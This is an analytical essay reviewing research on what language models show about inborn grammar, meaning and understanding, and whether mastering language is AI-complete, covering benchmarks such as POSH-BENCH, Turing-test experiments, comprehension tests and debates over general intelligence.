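Yang and colleagues built POSH-BENCH, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs, to test models on four constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar. The four are yes/no questions, "wanna", islands and binding. An island is a phrase that a question word cannot move out of. English speakers can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Binding governs what words like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, even though the sentence mentions a boy.

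The researchers trained models from scratch on 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. The three smaller amounts span the estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five. About three-quarters of the text in the smaller sets was transcribed speech, and most of the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. For the main experiment, they also removed the sentences that directly show which rule is correct from these sets, so the models trained on them had only indirect evidence. They left such sentences in the largest set.

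They compared three kinds of model. Transformers are the networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A 5-gram model uses smoothed counts to estimate the probability of each word from the four before it. The table gives the Transformers' scores and, for comparison, those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

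| Construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |
| Average | 63.6% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 73.7% |

After training on only 10 million words, the Transformers scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that indirect evidence is enough for some generalization. But a 5-gram model trained on the same text averaged 60.4%, and on questions it scored 60.7% to the Transformer's 55.7%. A model that uses only the previous four words cannot be applying a rule about whole phrases, so a score a little above 50% is weak evidence that a model has learned one. On "wanna", the 5-gram model scored 77.4%,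 almost the same as the Transformer. The sample pair, "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?", differs only in the first word, so a model might choose correctly just because one opening is more common.

The effect of more training text is better evidence. As the text grew from 10 to 100 million words, the Transformer's score on binding rose from 53% to 73% and the LSTM's from 50% to 76%, while the 5-gram model stayed below chance. None of the models made progress on questions, the standard example in the literature, at any size up to 100 million words. The LSTM's score on questions fell from 53% to 45% over the same range.

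Children improve faster. In earlier studies, they got 38% of such questions right from about age three to four and a half, and 80% over the next year or so. On binding, their accuracy rose from 57.5% soon after their fourth birthday to 89.4% soon after their sixth. These studies had children produce sentences or act them out, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the models'.

A shortage of decisive sentences does not seem to have held the models back. When Yang and colleagues restored those sentences at their natural rate, the Transformer scored 55.0% on questions after training on 10 million words, compared with 55.7% without them. Restoring the sentences had no consistent benefit across the other constructions either. A simpler explanation for GPT-2's poor result on "wanna" is that it learned mostly from written text, where the word is rare.

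If the models lack some bias that children have, adding one should help. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases in models trained on the 10-million-word set. They first trained some models on strings of nested brackets, to prepare them for phrases within phrases. They steered others towards the grammatical structure of each sentence, which a parsing program supplied. In others, they made distant words harder to use at first and gradually relaxed the limit, to mimic the growth of a child's working memory. Steering by structure gave the best results on broad tests of grammar such as BLiMP, followed by the memory limit. On POSH-BENCH the gains were smaller and less consistent. Steering helped with questions and binding, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

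None of these remedies brought the models up to children's level. Children may have a bias that nobody has yet built into a model, or they may get information from their surroundings that a transcript leaves out. Sight cannot be essential, since blind children learn language too.

### The BabyLM challenge

Yang and colleagues' work is part of a larger effort. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organizers hope to make training cheaper and to learn how children acquire grammar from so few words.

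*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP with the smaller allowance and 86% with the larger. Individual people score close to 90%, and the pooled judgement of 20 people reaches 96%. The gap between the model and people is fairly small on ordinary grammar but much wider on the rare constructions that the poverty argument relies on.

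Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the training resembles childhood. Most of the models they reviewed went through their text between three and ten times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organizers of the challenge replied that people can keep learning from sentences they remember, though they later limited entries to ten passes. If a model matched children after ten passes, the repetition would make its success hard to interpret, but repetition cannot explain the models' failures, because it gave them an advantage.

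Another complaint, which seems less damaging, is that the texts contain little speech addressed to children. Such speech made up about 10% of the training text of the winning entry in 2024, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used none. In one comparison, GPT-2-style models got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on Wikipedia. Tsimane children in Bolivia learn to talk even though adults address very little speech to them. Bazin and colleagues argue instead that if models were learning as children do, replacing speech with an encyclopedia ought to make a difference. It did on POSH-BENCH, where models trained on the speech-heavy text usually beat those trained on Wikipedia.

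### Parasitic gaps

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir looked for a construction so rare that even a model with far more text than a child might not learn it. They chose the parasitic gap:

*I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon.*

In "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", "who" is both the person the story is about and the person it will amuse, so there is a gap after "about" and another after "amuse". Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it is acceptable only if the second is there. If a name fills the second gap, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse Anna soon", the sentence is ungrammatical.

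Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences from templates. After "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy", a model that has learned the construction should give "soon" a higher probability than "you". GPT-2 did so in only 5.6% of the sets. In a more lenient test, GPT-2 only had to shift its probabilities in the right direction when the opening changed from "I know that John's talking to Mary" to "I know who John's talking to", and it did so in 68.8% of the sets. Lan and colleagues took these failures as support for the poverty argument.

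Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, reproduced both figures but attributed them to flaws in the test sentences. "John's talking to", for instance, can also mean "John is talking to". When they dropped the sets with this ambiguity, the scores rose only to 7.0% and 72.9%. They then tested GPT-2 on ten new sets with simpler wording, and it passed the strict test in six and the lenient one in eight.

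Ten sets are too few to show that GPT-2 had learned the construction. The new sentences also fill the later gap with a name instead of "you". Any particular name is much less likely than "you" after a verb like "annoy", which makes the strict test easier regardless of what the model has learned about gaps. The lenient test largely cancels this effect, and on that test the improvement over the original sentences was about one set in ten. Awkward wording probably explains some of the original failure, but may not explain most of it. GPT-2 is also a weak model by current standards, so its failure does not show that models can never learn the construction from text.

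### Impossible languages

Chomsky's best-known objection to programs like ChatGPT appears in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), written with Roberts and Watumull. They argue that inborn grammar limits the languages people can learn, whereas these programs learn possible and impossible ones "with equal facility". An impossible language might negate a sentence by inserting a word after the third word, whatever that third word is. No known language works like this, and a learner that found such rules as easy as real ones could not explain their absence.

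This would be a serious flaw in a theory of human language, but it would not stop a program from writing good English. Chomsky and colleagues also expected that a program might interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. They reported no test of either claim.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran the missing experiment. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme, and in others they reversed all or part of it. The most interesting versions use counting. In the version closest to English, a marker for the plural comes straight after the verb:

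*They clean P his very messy bookshelf.*

In the counting version, it comes four words later:

*They clean his very messy bookshelf P.*

The models learned the versions closest to English most efficiently. Randomly shuffled text was the hardest to predict, followed by text with fixed shuffles. The models also learned the counting rules less well, even though those rules look the least strange.

Critics replied that this does not show a humanlike preference. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the difficult languages are simply more complex or more random. This must be true of random shuffling, since no learner can predict an order chosen at random. Hunter (2025) also objected that Kallini and colleagues never compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, as the rules of human grammar do. In the counting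 experiment, both versions place the marker at a fixed distance from the verb, either zero words or four. A model could learn the shorter distance more easily without preferring rules about phrases.

The result itself may also be fragile. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the method with nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but reversing whole sentences did so for only two. Russian and Italian were harder for the model than every altered version of the other seven languages. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and used different training settings. They concede that such choices could change the outcome, but add that a good measure of learnability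 should not depend on them. In a smaller experiment, Wang and Ma found that GPT-2 had trouble with reversed English but, on the BabyLM text, almost none with a counting rule for negation. They trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence.

Both sides also cite research on people. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites brain-imaging experiments, including one by Musso and colleagues in 2003, as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. When people worked with impossible rules, activity fell in a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original experiment with Kallini, answer that the participants in Musso's study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If so, ease of learning does not cleanly separate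 the two kinds of language in people either, and it is a doubtful test for machines.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose redesigning models until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then studying which biases made the difference. They prefer this approach to the pass-or-fail test.

As a general claim, "equal facility" is wrong, because models learn some altered languages less easily. But there is little evidence that they share the human preference for rules about phrases. The experiments better support a preference for keeping related words close together.

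### Did language models refute Chomsky?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi claimed in 2023 that models that learn grammar from text without built-in linguistic rules undermine Chomsky's whole approach, including the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Katzir replied that models do not distinguish what is grammatical from what is merely likely. In 2024, Danny Fox and Katzir added that models also lack the distinction between knowing a language and using it. For example, "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most readers cannot process it. Jordan Kodner and colleagues also replied to Piantadosi, arguing that children need several orders of magnitude less language than the models do, and that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict.

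Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these. They think linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know, and that models do not replace it. But they reject the inference that a system trained on strings of words can learn only facts about strings. By the same logic, they say, people could represent only sounds, since they learn to speak from sounds. They cite experiments in which researchers altered the activity inside a network and found that related constructions shared some mechanisms. They also point out that the training task matters. Older networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order, but a network trained on the same data with a more realistic task learned the rule based on sentence structure.

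Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call Futrell and Mahowald's centrism "an illusion", and Bazin and colleagues list the pair among those who claim a refutation. Yet in their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald write that language models "do not argue against innate biases". They object only to the view that those biases must be specific to language and absolute. The biases could instead be soft preferences, some useful for many other tasks.

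The evidence shows that a network with no built-in grammar can learn most of English grammar, so inborn rules are not necessary for every possible learner. Supporting Piantadosi's stronger conclusion would require a model that learned as much from the amount of language a child gets, and nobody has built one.

### Machines and children

A machine can become grammatical by learning statistics from text, contrary to what some people thought, at least in languages with plenty of text. GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues used to check their test, scored over 90% on every type of sentence in it, including the questions that the small models failed on. Models still make more mistakes in languages with less text, such as Icelandic, but nothing suggests that statistical learning cannot in principle work for them.

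The small models' failures fit the view that children have inborn knowledge of grammar, but do not establish it. They show only that a few particular networks learn less efficiently than children do. A better general-purpose learner might succeed on the same input. If one did so after processing each sentence only once, it would show that a child could in principle learn grammar without inborn linguistic rules. Research on children would still be needed to determine whether they actually learn that way.

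## What tests of meaning and understanding show

A system can write grammatical sentences without understanding what they are about. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that this would always be true of a language model trained only on text, however much text it was given.

### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and can talk only by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

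The octopus manages small talk, because sentences like the ones B used to send are good enough. But according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail on questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

This prediction about behaviour turned out to be wrong for language models. Chatbots now give sensible instructions for building simple machines. A defender can reply that the octopus heard only two castaways, whereas chatbots were trained on carpentry manuals and physics textbooks, but a defender who says this concedes that more text could have supplied what the octopus was missing.

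*The Vector Grounding Problem* drops the prediction that the octopus will be found out. It still concludes that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, even if the people on the islands never notice the switch, because the octopus cannot connect the words to anything.

Whether a system can learn meaning by predicting text depends on what "meaning" is. Bender and Koller claimed that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Samuel Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), finds their argument convincing if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language. By that definition, a system that learns only from text has no access to meaning. Bowman points out that this would be true even of a translation program that built a detailed internal model of the world from text and used it to interpret every sentence.

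Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense allows a middle position. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in sense because they present it in different ways. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained on text alone lack reference, unless something induces it indirectly, but may have something like sense. A model could learn from books that the morning star appears before sunrise, that the evening star appears after sunset, and that they are the same object, without any link to the planet itself.

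The argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020, because it concerns models that learn from text alone. Developers now train many models on images too, let them run code and receive the results, and adjust them according to how good their answers were. The octopus in the story gets nothing comparable, because it never sees photographs of the beach or hears whether the catapult worked.

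### What a learner can work out from text alone

Plain text contains indirect evidence of what words mean, because people usually try to write true things. Code can contain more explicit evidence, because programmers write checks into it. For example, the line "assert x == 3" stops a program if x is not 3. Someone who often sees that line after "x = 3" in working code can infer that "x = 3" gives x the value 3.

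In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues studied how well an ideal learner could understand a language from evidence about which expressions have the same value. The learner may pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and it is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there. After finitely many questions, it has to store a description of each expression. It counts as understanding the language if these descriptions are enough to tell which expressions are equal in any context.

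The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals "2+6", and stores the position of the first match. "4+4" has the same first match, so it gets the same number. The learner can then recognise every equality between sums, even though it has never counted anything.

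Ordinary programs are harder, because a name can stand for different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages, each with a hidden number M that can be any whole number or infinity. Each program checks whether a given number is less than M. Suppose M is infinite. The learner checks whether "5 is less than M" has the same value as "true", then tries 1,000 and a million, and the answer is yes each time. The learner has to stop somewhere, and if it stops at a million, an M of 1,000,001 would have given the same answers. It therefore stores the same descriptions for both languages, and these must fail for one of them when a larger number comes up.

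The proof resembles Gold's, in which no finite set of examples can distinguish a very high maximum from no maximum. It is similarly strict, since the learner may never make a mistake, however large the number. If nobody uses numbers above a million, 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find M, because each can halve the remaining range. Someone who ran the programs a finite number of times and then had to commit to a description would face the same problem as someone learning from text. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely. For their small languages, they rule out error-free understanding in every possible case, which people do not have either.

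### Looking for the world inside a model

Some philosophers think that a model's internal states could represent the world in the way a map of the London Underground represents the network. The map has no contact with any train, but passengers can plan journeys with it because its stations connect in the same way as the real ones. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is strongest if representations can get their content only from causal or informational links to things. If they can also get it from a matching structure, a model might represent coconuts through an internal arrangement that mirrors how coconuts relate to palm trees, milk and gravity.

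There is some evidence of such a match. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Vision models represent pictures in the same form. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus argument with the finding that researchers can map word embeddings onto picture embeddings accurately enough to retrieve a visual concept from its word embedding alone. For instance, they can get from a language model's embedding of "cat" to a vision model's embedding of cats. This would be very surprising if text contained no information about how the visible world is organised.

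The match between the language model and the vision model is weaker evidence of understanding. Researchers usually align the two systems using examples of matching words and pictures, and the language model takes no part in this. If the vision model learned from captions, some of the similarity may also come from language. A network can also contain information that doesn't affect what it writes, so researchers have to test what models do as well.

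### Passing for a person

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of Turing's test in experiments they first reported in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and the rest recruited through a website that pays participants.

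For some of the tests, the researchers told the model to adopt a particular human character and style of writing.

| System | Told to play a character | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 21% |

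A perfect imitation of a person would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so the interrogators must have had a mistaken idea of how people write in such chats, and the model matched that idea more closely than real people did.

Differences in understanding cannot explain these scores. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without its instructions, but the instructions doubled its score. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

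Yampolskiy had argued that the Turing test was AI-complete. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version, and according to the university, models can also pass in 15-minute conversations. By Shieber's calculation, memorised replies alone could not get a machine through five minutes of open questioning, so the models must have composed replies to fit the conversation. This takes some grasp of what the other person has written, but much less than a month of joint work would.

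### Who kissed whom

Comprehension questions test meaning more directly. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) uses 40 of them, written with common verbs and proper names. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Lucy was one of Mary's victims (the answer is yes).

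In the version published in 2024, the researchers put each question to seven models six times, three times with no length limit and three times asking for a one-word answer. They also tested 400 people. Taken together, the models did not do reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time and Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, compared with about 90% for people. Even the most consistent model repeated its answer all three times on only 83% of items. One question stated that John read "to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether Franck was read to. Google's Gemini replied that it could not be sure, partly because it had no information about John's reading material.

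Dentella and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus, concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same questions to 120 new people and attributed much of the gap between models and humans to the test itself. Four in ten questions concern actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging. One example is whether Molly was kissed if Molly kissed Donna. The test counts "no" as correct, but a reader may reasonably assume that Donna kissed her back. People made more mistakes on these questions too.

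Goldberg and colleagues also suspected that people in the original study had looked back at the statements. In their own test, people answered 73% of questions correctly when they could not look back, and 85% when the statement and question appeared together. The researchers compared the lower figure with the models' one-word answers, of which GPT-4 got 81% right and Falcon 76%. That comparison favours the models, which still have the statement available when they answer. GPT-4 scored slightly lower than people who could reread. The researchers were also generous in places when they re-marked the models' longer answers. They defended a reply that Mary had been kissed, although part of its reasoning was that she "might have witnessed or joined" a kiss between two other people.

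A newer model has made much of this dispute outdated. Goldberg and colleagues gave the questions to a model from OpenAI's o1 family, and it got all of them right. Neither group of people averaged a perfect score. The questions were already public, so the model may have seen some of them. Even so, its perfect score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models of this kind cannot combine grammar with meaning.

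### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) argues that language and thought are separate abilities, which would help explain how a model can write well and still lose track of who kissed whom. The paper distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. It lets English speakers recognize that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason, know and act. It draws on abilities not specific to language, such as logic, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people are thinking.

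A model can recognise a grammatical construction without reliably inferring what it implies. Mahowald and colleagues cite research in which models recognised the pattern of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But when researchers added that the syntax was better, the models had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

The distinction comes from research on the brain. Imaging experiments compare brain activity while people read or listen to sentences with activity while they do other tasks, such as arithmetic. One set of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds reliably to language but not to arithmetic, logic, music or computer code. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set, the multiple demand network, which is active during many difficult tasks. Patients with more damage to this network tend to do worse on tests of reasoning.

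People with global aphasia provide further evidence. They can neither produce nor understand more than a few words, usually because of a stroke or a degenerative disease. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

The aphasia cases show that an adult can think without language, but they do not test whether language is AI-complete. If it is, nothing can master language without general intelligence, so a counterexample would have to speak well and reason badly. The imaging evidence is more relevant, because it suggests that people do not process sentences with the brain areas they use for formal reasoning.

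Early language models came closer to being counterexamples. GPT-2 completed "The meaning of life is" with several grammatical clauses, including "people are just machines", that made little sense together. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that the best models' formal competence in English was close to people's, but that their functional competence was patchy and often depended on extra training. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but they were fluent first, so formal competence does not require general intelligence.

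Functional competence is defined to include abilities beyond language. If mastering language also means having functional competence, the claim that natural language understanding is AI-complete still holds, but only in a wide sense of "understanding" that makes it true almost by definition.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Someone who can still play chess after losing language to a stroke probably learned the game, and much else, with the help of language.

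The philosopher Daniel Rothschild gives language a larger role. He argues that the success of language models at drawing inferences supports Daniel Dennett's 1996 speculation that a mind with language might be so different from one without it that we should not call both minds. Text is more compact than video, and Rothschild thinks this compactness makes it computationally feasible to reason about a wide range of subjects.

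Rothschild's view is compatible with the aphasia evidence, since people may learn to reason partly through language and keep that ability after they lose language. Mahowald and colleagues also accept that people put so much knowledge into words that models can acquire non-linguistic abilities from text. If so, a machine could gain general abilities by learning language, whereas the AI-complete claim held that it needed those abilities to master language.

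### Which kind of understanding research needs

People who disagree about whether models understand language often mean different things by "understand". Some mean reliable use, the ability to respond correctly to what people say in many situations, including unfamiliar ones. The Winograd schemas and the questions about kissing test this ability. Others mean grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about, which the octopus lacks. Still others mean conscious grasp, the experience of something making sense. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, appeals largely to this last sense. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese, and convinces the people outside the room without understanding the questions or the answers.

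A system can have either reliable use of language or grounding without the other. The octopus whose deception is never detected uses language reliably without grounding, while a thermostat has a causal connection to the temperature but cannot hold a conversation about it.

For a machine doing research, using language reliably matters most. If a colleague asks it to check whether a result holds on new data, it has to consistently run the right experiment. GPT-4 answered 83% of the comprehension questions correctly. A model that interpreted instructions correctly at that rate would get ten in a row right only about 16% of the time if its errors were independent.

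Grounding matters where it affects reliability. A chemist needs contact with real substances because no textbook lists every way a reaction can go wrong. Grounding is easier in AI research, since much of what its words refer to, such as code, training data and test scores, is already on a computer. A model that runs a program and reads the output has a causal connection to what it describes. Conscious understanding doesn't affect whether an experiment works, so a machine without it could still do research that people can check and use.

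## Whether language models refuted, bypassed or confirmed the claim

Researchers who agree about what language models can do still disagree about what this means for the claim that natural language understanding is AI-complete. Some think the models refuted the claim, because they mastered language without general intelligence. Others think the models bypassed it by producing the right words without the understanding that the claim was about. A third reading is that the models confirmed it, because the systems that mastered language turned out to be general. The claim may also have been badly posed, because "human-level language" was never a single threshold.

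### What each reading predicts

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives some of the best evidence that language models refuted the claim. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they sometimes fail at primary-school problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but anyone who subtracts the small ones gets 185. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. If so, models could keep improving at language while large gaps remained elsewhere.

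However, the models refute the claim only if they understand language as well as an adult and lack general intelligence. Few people believe both. Mitchell doubts that models understand language as people do, and the kiwi problem shows why the two conditions are hard to separate. Someone who subtracts the small kiwis has misread the question, so the mistake is evidence against both adult-level understanding and general intelligence.

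Vannacci (2026) gives the shortest statement of the bypass reading in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Vannacci argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. That standard seems too strict, because some mechanism accounts for everything a machine does, and people would also fail the test if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain.

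The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a more defensible version in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if they know that someone has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine that engineers trained to produce it than in a person. On this view, models should do well where they have had plenty of text or practice, and elsewhere make mistakes that nobody with real understanding would make. Salvaggio (2026) says in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. But Salvaggio concedes that the distinction matters little for programming, because code either runs or doesn't.

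Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the strongest case that language models confirmed the claim, in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that the models already have general intelligence, which they defined as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. Erika Johnson's summary for UC San Diego lists their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two. They did not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either.

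They were writing about general intelligence rather than AI-completeness. But if they are right, machines that began as text predictors became general, and we should expect them to keep gaining abilities in new areas.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the best argument that the question is badly posed. They reject a single scale of intelligence because any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose an adult scores 100 on both proofs and housework, while a machine scores 150 on proofs and 20 on housework. If proofs count for 80% of the total, the machine scores 124, which is above human level. If the two count equally, it scores 85, which is below. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field. They add that neither an obvious blunder nor excellence at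 one kind of task shows whether a system has general intelligence.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, writes that in September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

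These proofs weaken two arguments against general intelligence in machines. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they dismiss high test scores partly because the answers may have been in the training data. Answers in the training data cannot explain a proof that nobody had found before. However, their main argument is about open-ended environments, and proving a theorem does not test it.

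In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had discounted earlier AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. Their complaint that models depend on people to direct them is still partly valid. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier case, and says that Claude supplied a key idea near the end.

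The proofs are evidence of great ability in mathematics, but they provide little evidence of ability in other fields. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well because a computer can check the answers.

### Robots, offices and overconfidence

A task far from text is a better test of breadth. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen.

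GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Whether failing at the laundry counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues started by defining it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, but they set aside bodily skill, noting that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on movement. Daniel Story replied in the comments that they could not define general intelligence by human abilities and then call it biased to include motor control. The reply is fair, but the models' successes matter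 more here than their failures, because a system that only rearranged words should not have been able to play a given melody with a robot's hand in an unfamiliar room.

Models are uneven at office work too. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"; 吴, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on a test modelled on real office procedures. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Even 62.7% is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat what they have practised.

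Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models judged the reliability of news sources much as people did, but remained confident when there was little evidence and people were hesitant. This fits the bypass reading, because the models reached similar verdicts in a different way. If a model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate when it is wrong, people have to check its work even when most of its answers are good.

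### Whether abilities rise together

If language ability brings general intelligence with it, models that do well on one kind of test should do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the test scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 in the way psychologists analyse people's scores. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores on cognitive tests. Among the 19 models with complete results on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences.

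Some of that figure is unsurprising, since newer models tend to be better at everything. On a set of four tests, the share fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after developers began training models specifically to reason, but the later figure comes from only four models. Krakauer's results also suggest that understanding a sentence differs from being able to reason about anything. Across models, the correlation between WinoGrande, a pronoun test, and a competition mathematics test was 0.42, so either score accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

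### Why chess stayed put and language spread

Deep Blue did what people had once thought would take general intelligence, but its skill at chess brought no other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a driverless car could not make a legal move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera. In the Artificial Analysis test, the same language models attempted both kinds of task. One task was to find a checkmate in one move and play it with the robot's hand. Another was to walk to a goal without moving a package, and every model completed the walk every time.

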